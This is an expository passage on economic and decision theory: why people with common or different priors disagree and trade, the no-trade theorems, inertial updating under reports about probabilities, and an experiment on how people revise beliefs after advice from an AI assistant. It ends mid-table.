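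Defenders of the common prior reply, as Harsanyi did, that only different information can justify different beliefs. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gave a more specific argument based on where priors come from. Suppose Ann thinks that a random gene made her optimistic about oil prices and that another version of it made Bill pessimistic. To keep her prior, she must believe that it would have been different only if the actual chances had been different, while Bill's varies for reasons unrelated to oil. Bill must believe the reverse to keep his. Hanson concludes that two Bayesians cannot keep different priors if they agree closely enough about where those priors came from.

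This argument makes disagreement harder to defend, but it does not show that people will agree. Ann and Bill could still disagree about which of them had the more reliable upbringing. The argument also requires them to reason about a time before they had their priors. The economist Faruk Gul questioned whether a common prior makes sense when there was no such earlier stage.

### Disagreement and private information

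In *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, Gagnon-Bartsch considers zero-sum trades between people who have different priors and private information. He finds that when people take account of what others know and can write a rich variety of contracts, the direction of trade depends on their disagreement, not on who has which information, so someone with good news won't necessarily buy.

For example, suppose Ann gives expensive oil a prior probability of 0.6 and Bill gives it 0.4. Only Bill sees a survey result that is four times as likely if oil will be expensive as if it will not, and his probability rises to 0.73. If Ann ignored what he might know, she would sell him a claim that pays one dollar if oil is expensive, at a price between 60 and 73 cents. But if she works out from his offer what he has seen, her probability rises to 0.86, and she will not sell at any price he is willing to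 pay. If they trade at all, she will be the buyer, as she would be if she had seen the survey and Bill had not.

Gagnon-Bartsch proves this more generally. If trade in one direction creates a surplus, it can still do so after the two people swap information. Trade in the opposite direction is then never acceptable to both, provided they take full advantage of their disagreement. In an earlier summary of the work, he added that private information often impedes trade in these models, just as it does when priors are the same. Trades that people make in the direction of their private information are therefore poor evidence for different priors. He suggests that people's failure to consider what others know may explain such trades better.

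### Trades that no set of priors can produce

In *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, Ziv Hellman disputes the claim, made by some economists, that "anything can happen" without a common prior. A theorem about individual assets gives an example of what remains impossible. In *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, Galanis (2025) asks when an asset cannot be traded whatever people's priors are. He says there is common knowledge trade if each person's expected value for the asset is common knowledge and at least two of these values differ.

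The answer depends on a property called threshold verifiability. An asset has this property if its value is the same in every state reachable from the actual one by the chain of overlapping cells in Aumann's proof. An asset whose value varies across those states also has it if, for some number x, some person knows in one of their reachable cells that the value is below x and knows in another that it is above x.

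Suppose an oil well is worth 0, 40 or 100. An expert can tell whether it is dry but not how much oil it holds, and an investor knows nothing beyond their prior. Whatever the expert's prior, they expect the well to be worth 0 if it is dry and between 40 and 100 if it is not. The investor doesn't know whether the well is dry, so neither the expert's expected value nor a disagreement about it can be common knowledge. The well is threshold verifiable, for example with x at 20.

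Galanis proves that threshold verifiability is also necessary if the asset has a different value in every state. If the condition fails, the ranges of possible values in each person's cells overlap. We can choose a number in the overlap and give the person posteriors that make the asset's expected value equal to this number in every cell. A weighted average of these posteriors is a prior that produces them. If we do the same for somebody else with a different number, it is common knowledge that the two people disagree about the asset's expected value.

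People with different priors can trade even when their combined information reveals an asset's value. In one of Galanis's examples with four states, an asset pays 1 in states 1 and 4 and costs its owner 1 in states 2 and 3. Person 1 learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and person 2 learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}, so together they always know the state. Person 1's prior is 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, while person 2's is 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Whatever they learn, person 1 expects the asset to pay −1/3 on average and person 2 expects it to pay 1/3, so person 2 will buy it from person 1 at a price of zero, for example.

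The theorem applies to particular assets, not to every bet people could make about the same facts. For example, the investor could pay the expert 1 if the well is worth 100 and 1/3 if it is dry, and receive 1 if it is worth 40. An expert who considers 100 twice as likely as 40 expects to gain 1/3 after either test result. An investor who assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to values of 0, 40 and 100 also expects to gain 1/3.

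Announcements can also make trade possible. If the expert reveals that the well is not dry, only the values 40 and 100 remain, and neither person can tell them apart. They may then disagree about the well's value forever. Galanis shows that agreement is guaranteed if threshold verifiability still holds once nobody learns anything new from further announcements, and in that case everyone knows the value.

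Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, illustrate the condition. Galanis argues that companies can issue them only because everyone knows that no scientist can predict with certainty that a hurricane of a given size will strike. The bonds usually last one to five years. He suggests that over much longer periods, scientists could be almost certain of a disaster, and nobody would trade the bonds.

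### One announcement, two readings

People can also start with the same opinion but disagree about what a public announcement means. Eugene Kandel and Neil Pearson modeled this in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets* (1995), after observing that most models of speculative markets assume everyone interprets public information identically.

Some simple numbers show how the mechanism works. Suppose A and B both expect a company's shares to be worth 100 each. The company then announces a figure of 110, which both regard as the true value plus an error. They think that the value and the error are normally distributed and equally variable, so Bayes' rule gives equal weight to the prior estimate and the announcement, corrected for any expected bias:

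new estimate = ½ × 100 + ½ × (announced figure − expected overstatement).

A thinks the company is as likely to understate its value as to overstate it, and that these errors cancel out on average. B thinks managers overstate the value by 20 on average.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the announcement | 100 | 100 |
| Announced figure | 110 | 110 |
| Figure after correction for bias | 110 | 90 |
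| Estimate after the announcement | 105 | 95 |

The announcement is good news for A and bad news for B, and any figure between 100 and 120 would have this effect. In terms of the earlier theory, A and B assign different likelihood ratios to the same signal. Two fully insured people who update this way will want to bet on the company's value, though they had no reason to bet before the announcement. If B had shared A's view of managers, both estimates would have risen to 105 and neither would have wanted to trade.

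The average estimate is still 100, so A may buy from B without the share price moving. Kim and Verrecchia (1991), in *Trading Volume and Price Reactions to Public Announcements*, instead model people who read the news in the same way but knew different amounts beforehand. In their model, the volume of trade is proportional to the size of the price change, so there is no trade unless the price moves.

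Suppose A and B both expect no bias, but B already knew more about the company and so gives the announcement a weight of only a quarter. A figure of 108 moves A's estimate to 104 and B's to 102, which may lead them to trade if they can trade only the shares and not more detailed contracts on the shares' value. A figure of 100 moves neither estimate, so the price does not change and they have no reason to trade.

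### What trading around announcements can tell us

Kandel and Pearson tested the assumption that everyone interprets news in the same way. They compared trading volume with stock returns around public announcements and found that earnings announcements led to unusually heavy trading even when prices hardly moved, which did not fit the assumption. They also examined how stockbrokers' analysts revised their earnings forecasts after announcements, and concluded that these revisions, too, seemed inconsistent with the assumption.

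Bamber, Barron and Stober (1999) connected the two kinds of evidence. They measured differences in interpretation from how analysts changed their forecasts of a company's annual earnings after it announced quarterly earnings. Their results supported Kandel and Pearson's claim that trading that coincides with small price changes reflects different interpretations of the news.

Heavy trading at a steady price does not prove that people interpreted a company's earnings differently, because they may also trade for other reasons. Kondor (2011), in *The more we know on the fundamental, the less we agree*, proposed that people may trade because they plan to hold a stock for different lengths of time. Someone who will sell next week cares less about what the company is worth than about what other people will pay for the stock. An announcement can therefore bring estimates of the company's value closer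 together while pushing forecasts of the stock's price further apart. Data on volume and prices may look much the same under either explanation. This matters beyond stocks, since *The more we know, the less we agree*, a later test of Kondor's theory, describes increases in trading after public news across various markets over five decades.

Analysts' forecasts help to separate the explanations because they are about earnings, not the price at which the analyst hopes to sell. Under Bayes' rule, two analysts who start with the same forecast and the same uncertainty, and agree about what an announcement means, cannot revise their forecasts in opposite directions. But analysts may know different things about a company, which may affect how they interpret its results. They also don't do most of the trading. The forecasts are therefore good evidence against the simple model in which everyone reads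 public news alike, but weaker evidence that investors with exactly the same information would disagree.

### Why more data may not end the disagreement

Economists often defend the common prior by arguing that two people who see enough of the same evidence will eventually agree, even if they started far apart. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that this depends on how certain people are about what the evidence means.

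In the standard case, a state is either good or bad, and everyone knows that 70 per cent of signals will be favourable if it is good and 30 per cent if it is bad. After enough signals, the proportion of favourable ones reveals the state. But people with these beliefs would also become certain that the state was good if 90 per cent of signals were favourable, although they believe this should never happen in the long run. They would attribute the extra favourable signals to chance, however many signals they had seen.

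Acemoglu and colleagues instead allow people some doubt about the model. In their example, inspectors find radioactive residue in a country. Residue at three sites might look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but if the inspectors found it everywhere, they would wonder whether their instruments were reacting to something else.

A version of the economists' two-state example shows how such doubts can keep people from agreeing. A and B both start with a probability of 1/2 that the state is good. A is 99 per cent confident that signals match the state between 69 and 71 per cent of the time. B is 99 per cent confident that they match it between 74 and 76 per cent of the time. Each leaves a 1 per cent chance that the signals are useless, in which case every long-run frequency of signals is equally likely in either state. These doubts are independent of which state has occurred.

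Suppose that 70 per cent of an unlimited number of signals are favourable. For A, this frequency is about 5,000 times more likely in the good state than in the bad one, so A becomes almost certain that the state is good. B did not expect this frequency in either state, so B concludes that the signals are useless and still gives the good state a probability of 1/2. If the frequency had been 75 per cent, B would have become almost certain and A would have stayed at 1/2.

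Before seeing any signals, each person is about 99 per cent sure that they will learn the truth and that the other will not. Reducing their doubts makes each more confident of this but does not bring them closer to agreement. This holds however close their expected frequencies are, provided their ranges are narrow enough not to overlap.

After seeing the long-run frequency, A and B will still both expect 70 per cent of later signals to be favourable, so they have no reason to bet on the next one. They disagree about what the signals reveal about the state. A bet on the state would attract both of them, but they would need some other way of observing the state to settle the bet.

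Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every standard model has some nearby model in which substantial disagreement lasts forever, though not every small doubt has that effect. In a canonical example, disagreement can persist when the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not when it falls off as quickly as in a normal distribution. They also show that people's beliefs can remain very close for a long time before separating again, so a long period of agreement does not prove that people share a model of the evidence. At first, the data provide only coarse information, which people interpret in almost the same way. Later, the data become precise enough for small differences between models to matter.

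### When people do not keep to their plans

Trade can also return when people share a prior and agree about what the news means, if one of them does not follow through on earlier plans. A person is dynamically consistent if learning that an event has occurred does not change how they rank plans that differ only in what happens if that event occurs. People who maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule are dynamically consistent.

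A and B are again at (5, 5), with even priors and the test that is positive with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. After a positive result, B moves to 2/3, as Bayes' rule requires, but A overreacts and moves to 0.8. If we treat both as risk neutral for small stakes, they now want a bet in which A wins one cent from B in state 1 and pays B three cents in state 2.

Before the test, A would have rejected a plan to make this bet after a positive result. A thought the chance of a positive result was 0.4 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, so the plan had an expected loss of 0.2 cents. After seeing the positive result, A expects to gain 0.2 cents from the same bet.

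The no-trade result does not require full dynamic consistency. In his 2021 article, Galanis divides dynamic consistency into a forward condition, which requires that a preference held before the news still be held after it, and a backward condition, which requires that a preference held after the news also have been held before it. Speculative trade is impossible if everyone satisfies just the weaker version of the forward condition mentioned earlier, which applies only when a person would not move even part of the way towards the alternative.

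Galanis calls this minimum condition Weak Forward Consistency. His proof that it is sufficient uses the subjective beliefs introduced by Rigotti and colleagues. These are the probabilities that, used as prices for claims on each state, would leave a person unwilling to trade away from their current position. Suppose it is common knowledge after the news that everyone strictly prefers some trade. Weak Forward Consistency then implies that, within each of a person's cells, the trade has a positive expected value under each of their subjective beliefs. Adding up the cells gives a plan with a positive expected value before the news. Everyone would have gained by moving slightly towards this plan, so the starting allocation was not efficient.

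For the converse, Galanis takes any person who violates the condition and constructs a partner who obeys it. The partner is risk neutral, has one of the first person's subjective beliefs as a prior, and updates by Bayes' rule. Their starting allocation is efficient, but after both receive the same public news, the first person strictly wants to trade and the partner is willing.

The violation need not be a simple mistake like A's overreaction. Suppose somebody draws one ball from an urn of 90, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, with at least 15 of each of those two colours. A receives a unit if the ball is black or yellow, and B receives a unit if it is red or yellow. A judges every position by the mix of balls least favourable to it, while B is risk neutral and assumes that there are 30 balls of each colour.

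| | A's original position | B's original position |
|---|---|---|
| Worst chance of winning, before any news | 60/90 = 0.67 | 45/90 = 0.50 |
| Worst chance of winning, if the ball is not yellow | 15/45 = 0.33 | 30/75 = 0.40 |

Before the draw, A prefers their own position, and no trade would make both better off. Then both learn that the ball is not yellow. If A updates each possible mix by Bayes' rule and again looks at the worst case, A now prefers B's position. B thinks red and black are equally likely and will swap for a tiny fee. The trade involves no private information, and neither person has a single probability that the other thinks is wrong.

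A could avoid the swap by continuing to judge both positions as parts of the original plan. This would violate consequentialism, the principle that preferences after the news should not depend on earlier choices or on outcomes that are no longer possible. Galanis shows that the no-trade result holds without this principle, as long as people satisfy Weak Forward Consistency. They may still give weight to what they chose before or what they might have received.

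Laboratory experiments suggest that people do not always keep to their plans. Galanis cites an experiment by Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort, who used an urn with unknown proportions of some colours and found that participants violated dynamic consistency. Such an experiment can isolate how individuals respond to news because the experimenters control what participants know, but it does not test a market. It supports the idea that people may have preferences that make speculative trade possible, but does not show how often two such people would trade.

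The economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that mistakes in handling information can also lead to trade between people with a common prior. Unawareness is a related case. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Inspector Gregory overlooks the significance of a dog doing nothing in the night until Sherlock Holmes points it out. Someone who is not considering a possibility cannot ask whether a willing trading partner knows something about it. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) uses a model based on ordinary sets of states to show that unawareness is compatible with speculative trade.

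## How people with the same prior can disagree after the same report

In the October 2026 version of *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Adam Dominiak, Matthew Kovach and Gerelt Tserenjigmid describe two people who have the same prior and fully trust the same public report, but end up with different posteriors. Both follow rules that reduce to Bayes' rule when the news is that an event has occurred. They disagree because this report is about probabilities and does not rule out any state. The case seems to involve none of the earlier sources of disagreement, in which people had different priors, read a signal differently or did not keep to their plans.

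### Reports about probabilities

Suppose a treatment may bring a patient no improvement (state 1), partial improvement (state 2) or full recovery (state 3), with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If a doctor learns that the patient will not recover fully, Bayes' rule applies as usual. But a study may find that similar patients have an 84 per cent chance of not recovering fully. All three states are still possible, and the finding rules out only the probability distributions that give states 1 and 2 a total probability other than 0.84.

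Dominiak and colleagues define general information as a set of admissible probability distributions over the states. (For technical reasons, the set must be closed and either convex or finite.) If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the probabilities of the three states, the definition covers all of these reports:

| Kind of report | Example | Admissible distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The patient will not recover fully | q₁ + q₂ = 1 |
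| Event with a stated probability | The chance of not recovering fully is 84 per cent | q₁ + q₂ = 0.84 |
| Interval | That chance is between 84 and 95 per cent | 0.84 ≤ q₁ + q₂ ≤ 0.95 |
| Comparison | Partial improvement is at least three times as likely as none | q₂ ≥ 3q₁ |
| List of models | One of two models is correct | (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) and (0.335, 0.405, 0.26) |

To apply Bayes' rule to the last four reports, the doctor would need to know how likely each report was in each state. This would require thinking in advance about everything the study might say. Dominiak and colleagues consider this unrealistic, especially when the information comes from an opaque source, such as an algorithm.

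### Inertial updating

Under the alternative, inertial updating, a person accepts the report and adopts the distribution closest to their prior among those consistent with the report. If the prior is already consistent with the report, they keep it.

The result depends on how the person measures distance. Dominiak and colleagues concentrate on a family of measures that they call Bayesian divergences. If pᵢ is the prior probability of state i, the distance to a distribution q is

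d(q) = −[p₁σ(q₁/p₁) + p₂σ(q₂/p₂) + p₃σ(q₃/p₃)],

where σ is a strictly concave function with σ(1) = 0. Each ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is the factor by which the probability of a state would change. If nothing changes, every ratio is 1 and the distance is zero. Any other distribution has a positive distance.

Many functions σ satisfy these conditions. In the paper's example, Alice uses σ(x) = ln x, which makes the distance the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from information theory. Bob uses σ(x) = √x − 1, which makes it 1 minus the sum of √(pᵢqᵢ). (They are not the Alice and Bob who traded fruit.)

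### Where Alice and Bob must agree

The report that the chance of not recovering fully is 84 per cent requires the total probability of states 1 and 2 to rise from 0.7 to 0.84. Their probabilities must therefore rise by an average factor of 1.2, with each state's factor weighted by its prior probability. Because σ is strictly concave, unequal factors with this average give a lower average value of σ, and so a greater distance, than equal factors. The closest posterior therefore multiplies both probabilities by 1.2, which gives (0.48, 0.36, 0.16).

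This argument uses only the concavity of σ, so the answer is the same for Alice, Bob and anyone else with a Bayesian divergence. If the stated probability is 1, the answer is (0.57, 0.43, 0), the same as under Bayes' rule. Alice's logarithm is infinite at zero, so her measure needs a small technical fix in that case. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the same rule for stated probabilities in 1965.

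They also agree when the report gives an interval. For any σ, the smallest possible distance grows as the total for states 1 and 2 moves away from 0.7 in either direction. If the interval is 0.84 to 0.95, everyone raises the total to 0.84 and shares the posterior above. If it is 0.6 to 0.8, everyone keeps the prior because the interval already contains 0.7.

Other measures of distance do not have this property. Someone who used straight-line distance would add 0.07 to each of the first two probabilities and reach (0.47, 0.37, 0.16). This changes the odds between no improvement and partial improvement, although the study provided no information about those odds.

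Dominiak and colleagues call their family Bayesian because it preserves such odds. They prove that an inertial updater preserves them exactly when a version of dynamic consistency holds for events with stated probabilities. Under this condition, learning an event's probability must not change how a person ranks two plans that differ only within that event. Among distances that sum a smooth term for each state, essentially only the Bayesian divergences meet this requirement. The requirement does not determine how people should respond to comparisons or lists of models.

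### Where they can part

Suppose the report is that partial improvement is at least three times as likely as no improvement. Under the prior, partial improvement is less likely than no improvement, so the two probabilities must change by different factors. How much each one changes, and whether the probability of state 3 also changes, depends on σ.

| Report | Alice's posterior | Bob's posterior |
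|---|---|---|
| Event | (0.571, 0.429, 0) | (0.571, 0.429, 0) |
| Stated probability or interval | (0.48, 0.36, 0.16) | (0.48, 0.36, 0.16) |
| Comparison | (0.175, 0.525, 0.3) | (0.169, 0.507, 0.324) |
| List of models | (0.335, 0.405, 0.26) | (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) |

After the comparison, Alice keeps full recovery at 0.3, while Bob raises it to 0.324. Alice's measure is the only Bayesian divergence that never changes the probabilities of the other states after a comparison of this kind. If people are instead told that two events are equally likely, the person whose σ has the more concave derivative gives less probability to those two events and more to everything else (Proposition 10 in the paper). Bob's derivative is more concave than Alice's.

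Philosophers had already met this problem in the Judy Benjamin puzzle, which Bas van Fraassen published in 1981. Judy is a soldier lost in an area with four equally likely quadrants, two in Blue territory and two in Red. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in the headquarters company's quadrant. The puzzle is whether this message should change her probability of being in Blue territory.

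In *Probability Update*, Grove and Halpern discuss the natural answer that the report should not change the probability of Blue territory. Under this answer, each Blue quadrant stays at 1/4, and the Red quadrants become 3/8 and 1/8. Alice would reach the same answer, but Bob would raise the probability of Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.517. Minimum relative entropy, a widely used method that swaps the prior and the posterior in Alice's formula, would raise it to about 0.533. The distance it minimizes is also a Bayesian divergence.

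Some such disagreement is unavoidable (Proposition 8). If there are at least four states, or three states whose prior probabilities are not all equal, then any two distinct Bayesian divergences with smooth σ lead to different posteriors after some report. Two divergences are distinct unless one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. To prove the proposition, suppose two people agreed after every report that lists two models. They would then rank all distributions in the same order of distance from the prior, and Dominiak and colleagues show that this is possible only if their divergences are not distinct.

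Proposition 9 identifies the pairs of models that everyone ranks the same way. Suppose a faulty instrument observes the state and displays a state, possibly the wrong one, with fixed probabilities of each error. If its displays follow the prior whenever the true states do, and follow model q whenever the true states follow model q′, then q is at least as close to the prior as q′ under every Bayesian divergence. If no such instrument exists, q′ is closer under some Bayesian divergence.

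The instrument can only average the ratios of new to prior probabilities, which makes them less extreme. For example, everyone agrees that a model halfway between q′ and the prior is closer to the prior than q′ is. If neither of two models comes from the other by such averaging, some pair of Bayesian divergences will rank them in opposite orders.

### The panel's two models

In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob are policymakers who share the prior (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). A scientific panel reports that the true distribution is either model 1, (0.3, 0.375, 0.325), or model 2, (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). Alice adds up the terms pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), while Bob adds up the terms √(pᵢqᵢ) and subtracts the total from 1.

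| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, model 1 | 0.11507 | −0.06694 | −0.02401 | 0.02412 |
| Alice, model 2 | 0.07093 | −0.09003 | 0.04293 | 0.02383 |
| Bob, model 1 | 0.34641 | 0.33541 | 0.31225 | 0.00593 |
| Bob, model 2 | 0.36606 | 0.34857 | 0.27928 | 0.00609 |

Alice adopts model 2 and Bob adopts model 1. She gives state 2 a probability of 0.405 and he gives it 0.375. This difference is enough to make a small bet attractive to both.

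Model 1 cuts the prior probability of state 1 by 25 per cent, while model 2 raises that of state 2 by 35 per cent. Alice's measure gives large proportional cuts more weight relative to large rises than Bob's does, so she avoids model 1. By Proposition 9, this pair can divide people. The ratios to the prior are 0.75, 1.25 and 1.08 under model 1, and 0.84, 1.35 and 0.87 under model 2. No average of model 2's ratios can be as low as 0.75, and no average of model 1's can be as high as 1.35.

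Both choices are close, as Alice's two distances differ by about 1 per cent and Bob's by about 3 per cent. Much of their disagreement arises because the panel excludes mixtures of the two models. If it had included every mixture, Alice would have chosen about (0.318, 0.391, 0.291) and Bob about (0.317, 0.389, 0.294). The gap between their probabilities for state 2 would have shrunk from 3 percentage points to less than 0.2. A list that leaves out mixtures can therefore turn a slight difference in how people measure distance into a much larger difference of opinion.

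### Whether both of them are Bayesian

Alice and Bob respond only to the report's content. A stricter Bayesian would also consider how likely the panel was to issue that report in each state. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* uses the Monty Hall puzzle to show why this matters. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If the contestant learns only that the car is not behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 are equally likely.

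Suppose a contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. The host never opens the contestant's door or the one with the car. If he chooses at random when he has a choice, he opens door 3 half the time when the car is behind door 1 and always when it is behind door 2, so the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 2/3. Another contestant might think that the host opens door 3 whenever he can, and would put that probability at only 1/2. The two contestants have the same prior over doors and see the same thing, but they disagree about how often the host would open door 3 if the car were behind door 1.

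The content of a message is enough to update on only if the message is equally likely in every state it leaves possible. Grünwald and Halpern found that this condition holds rather rarely. They concluded that working only with the original states is "likely to give highly misleading answers", and that the problem is worse when the information is not an event.

We can try to meet this objection by including the report in each state, so that a state specifies both what happens to the patient and what the panel reports. The report is then an event, and Bayes' rule applies. But Dominiak and colleagues show that this places almost no restriction on how people update. They consider any finite collection of possible reports that includes every event. An updating rule has to meet only one condition: when a person learns that an event has occurred, the probability of each state outside it falls and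 the probability of each state inside it does not. For any such rule, some likelihoods make all its posteriors consistent with Bayes' rule.

A Bayesian's prior must be a weighted average of their possible posteriors, as in Samet's proof, and the condition guarantees that suitable positive weights exist. The likelihood of a report in a given state is then the report's weight times the ratio of the posterior to the prior for that state. Alice and Bob both meet the condition, but so would almost anyone, including people whose responses to the panel seem absurd.

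The likelihoods themselves are more informative. The table shows each posterior divided by the prior, then the likelihoods Alice and Bob must assign to the report if each expected it with probability 1/2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: posterior divided by prior | 0.838 | 1.350 | 0.867 |
| Bob: posterior divided by prior | 0.750 | 1.250 | 1.083 |
| Alice: likelihood of the report | 0.419 | 0.675 | 0.433 |
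| Bob: likelihood of the report | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

Alice responds as if the report were evidence against full recovery, and Bob as if it were evidence for it. She must consider the report about 1.03 times as likely in state 3 as in state 1, and he must consider it 1.44 times as likely. These ratios don't depend on how probable each person thought the report was, because changing that probability would multiply all three of that person's likelihoods by the same factor. Alice's and Bob's beliefs are therefore not concordant. They also fail Milgrom and Stokey's weaker condition for public news to cause no trade, which is that everyone assigns the news the same likelihood ratios. In this respect, Alice and Bob are like the investors who disagree about whether a company exaggerates its earnings.

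The example in Dominiak and colleagues does not meet the premises of Aumann's agreement theorem, which is a more precise description than theirs, that the theorem does not hold. Aumann assumed a single prior over states detailed enough to determine what each person learns. If the states leave out the panel's report, the report is not an event and the theorem does not cover it. If the states include the report, Alice and Bob must have different priors over them, because a common prior would give them the same likelihoods. They have a common prior only over what happens to the patient. The example is therefore not a counterexample to Aumann's theorem or to the no-trade theorem.

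Another result in the paper supports this interpretation. If people know the likelihoods, inertial updating can reproduce the usual Bayesian posterior for every Bayesian divergence, provided the set of admissible distributions representing the message is chosen to suit each person's σ. Alice and Bob would then agree because they had the same likelihoods, even though their sets of admissible distributions might differ.

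The Judy Benjamin puzzle also shows that the "anything goes" result depends on which other reports are possible. As Grünwald and Halpern recount, Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1986 that no larger set of states makes conditioning agree with minimum relative entropy in this puzzle. This is because minimum relative entropy raises the probability of Blue territory whatever odds headquarters gives, unless they are even. If Judy expects only messages of this kind, her possible posteriors cannot average out to her prior of 1/2. Bob has the same problem, but Alice does not. Dominiak and colleagues avoid it by also allowing messages such as "you are in Red territory", which lower the probability of Blue. Whether Bob can count as a Bayesian therefore depends on which other messages he thought he might receive.

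In practice, people may have no answer to that question. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that Judy could not have known what form the larger set of states should take until she heard the message. This is the main argument for inertial updating, which gives people a way to update when they have no likelihoods. But it doesn't specify which σ to use, and nothing in the report can show whether Alice or Bob has chosen better.

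### An experiment with AI recommendations

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied how people respond to advice when they may not know how it was produced (DGP stands for data-generating process). In the experiment, 377 US residents saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely it was that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then told them that the person was more likely over 21 or more likely under 21, and they could revise their answer. They could earn a six-dollar bonus, which gave them a reason to report their beliefs honestly. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

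About half the participants received no information about the AI's reliability. The others learned that it was right about 76 per cent of the time overall, 83 per cent for people over 21 and 70 per cent for those under 21.

The researchers used a weighted version of inertial updating, because people may not fully trust an AI. They interpreted "more likely over 21" as meaning that the probability is at least 1/2. Someone who already thinks so keeps their prior p, while someone below 1/2 moves part of the way there:

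posterior = w × p + (1 − w) × ½.

The weight w on the prior is the model's only free parameter, and the researchers estimated it at 0.44. They compared the model with a generalised form of Bayes' rule that has three parameters. The generalised rule allows for people giving too much or too little weight to their priors and to the AI's likelihoods, and leaning towards one of the two answers.

The researchers had planned to judge each model by how well it predicted answers not used to fit it. They split the data at random 100 times, and weighted inertial updating predicted better than the generalised Bayesian model every time. They also calculated each model's completeness, which is 0 if the model predicts no better than assuming nobody changes their mind, and 1 if it captures all the predictable variation in people's responses. Weighted inertial updating scored 0.914, and the generalised Bayesian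 model scored 0.42.

People who were almost certain account for much of the difference. When participants gave a probability of at most 0.1 and the AI disagreed, their average answer rose from 0.025 to 0.318. Weighted inertial updating predicts 0.29 for someone who starts at 0.025. Bayes' rule with the AI's actual likelihoods predicts only about 0.07 if the advice is independent evidence, because someone so confident should need much stronger evidence to change their mind. Weighted inertial updating does less well for people who were unsure. Those who started between 0.4 and 0.5 moved by about 0.08 when the AI said "over 21", but it predicts a move of at most 0.056.

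These results do not show that people minimise a distance. A rival model, the contraction rule, scored 0.909, though it needs four parameters. It assumes that people move part of the way towards a fixed belief that depends on the advice but not on their prior. The averages also hide differences between participants. When Kovach and colleagues fitted all three models to each person separately, the generalised Bayesian model predicted best for 38 per cent of them, more than either of the others.

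Participants responded almost the same way whether or not they knew how reliable the AI was. The researchers conclude that participants reacted more to the content of the recommendation than to its likelihoods. But this also means their behaviour was not limited to situations where the likelihoods are unknown.

The experiment cannot show whether people differ in the way Alice and Bob do. It had only two states, over 21 and under 21, and the AI's advice restricted a single probability to an interval. In that case, every Bayesian divergence gives the same prediction. A test would need at least three states and reports such as comparisons or lists of models. The participants also did not trade with each other, so the experiment is not direct evidence about betting.

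It does point to a simpler reason people with the same prior could disagree, which is that some trust the source more than others. Of the 377 participants, 32 never changed an answer. Suppose one of them and someone with a weight of 0.44 both start at 0.1 and hear that the person is more likely over 21. The first stays at 0.1 and the second moves to 0.32, a much larger gap than the one between Alice and Bob.

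## When two different posteriors make a bet attractive to both sides

After the panel's report, Alice gives the three states probabilities of 0.335, 0.405 and 0.26, and Bob gives them 0.3, 0.375 and 0.325. *Inertial Updating with General Information* uses this disagreement to construct a trade. Alice and Bob each start with 5 units in every state and have square-root utility. If state 2 occurs, Bob gives Alice 0.30 units, and otherwise she gives him 0.19. Both prefer this bet to keeping 5 units for certain, although both are risk-averse and neither faced any risk before.

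Under conditions set out below, any two fully insured people with different posteriors can find such a trade, however slight their disagreement.

### Why a small enough bet attracts both

Suppose Alice has posterior p and Bob has posterior q. If the posteriors differ, p gives some state s a higher probability than q does, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. If Alice buys a claim from Bob that pays one unit in state s, at a price r between q_s and p_s, she expects to gain p_s − r and he expects to gain r − q_s, both positive.

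In the trade above, Alice in effect pays 0.19 for a claim to 0.49 units in state 2, a price of 0.388 per unit. She values the claim at 0.405 per unit and Bob values it at 0.375, so she expects to gain 0.00845 units and he expects to gain 0.00625.

They also have to bear some risk, but the cost of risk shrinks faster than the expected gain as the bet gets smaller. Suppose someone with a safe amount a takes a bet that pays εz, where z varies across states and ε sets the size of the bet. Their expected utility is

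E[u(a + εz)] = u(a) + εu′(a)E[z] + ½ε²u″(a)E[z²] + smaller terms,

where E is the average under their own beliefs. The second term on the right is the benefit of a favourable bet, and it is proportional to ε. The third term is the cost of risk. It is negative for a risk-averse person and proportional to ε². If E[z] is positive, the benefit therefore outweighs the cost once ε is small enough.

This table shows how the size of Bob's trade with Alice affects him. The net gain is the change in his certainty equivalent, and the cost of risk is his expected gain minus the net gain.

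| Size of trade | Bob's expected gain | Cost of risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.00063 | 0.00003 | 0.00060 |
| As proposed | 0.00625 | 0.00285 | 0.00340 |
| Double | 0.01250 | 0.01154 | 0.00096 |
| Triple | 0.01875 | 0.02634 | −0.00759 |

If the two posteriors are equal, no bet will attract both people, because one person's expected gain is the other's expected loss, and a risk-averse person won't leave a safe position without expecting to gain.

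Billot and colleagues point out that proving that disagreement leads to betting requires only smooth utility, not risk aversion. Proving that agreement rules out betting does require risk aversion, or at least the weaker condition on fully insured people that Ghirardato and Siniscalchi use.

### What Alice and Bob gain

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the safe 5 units | 2.23607 | 2.23607 |
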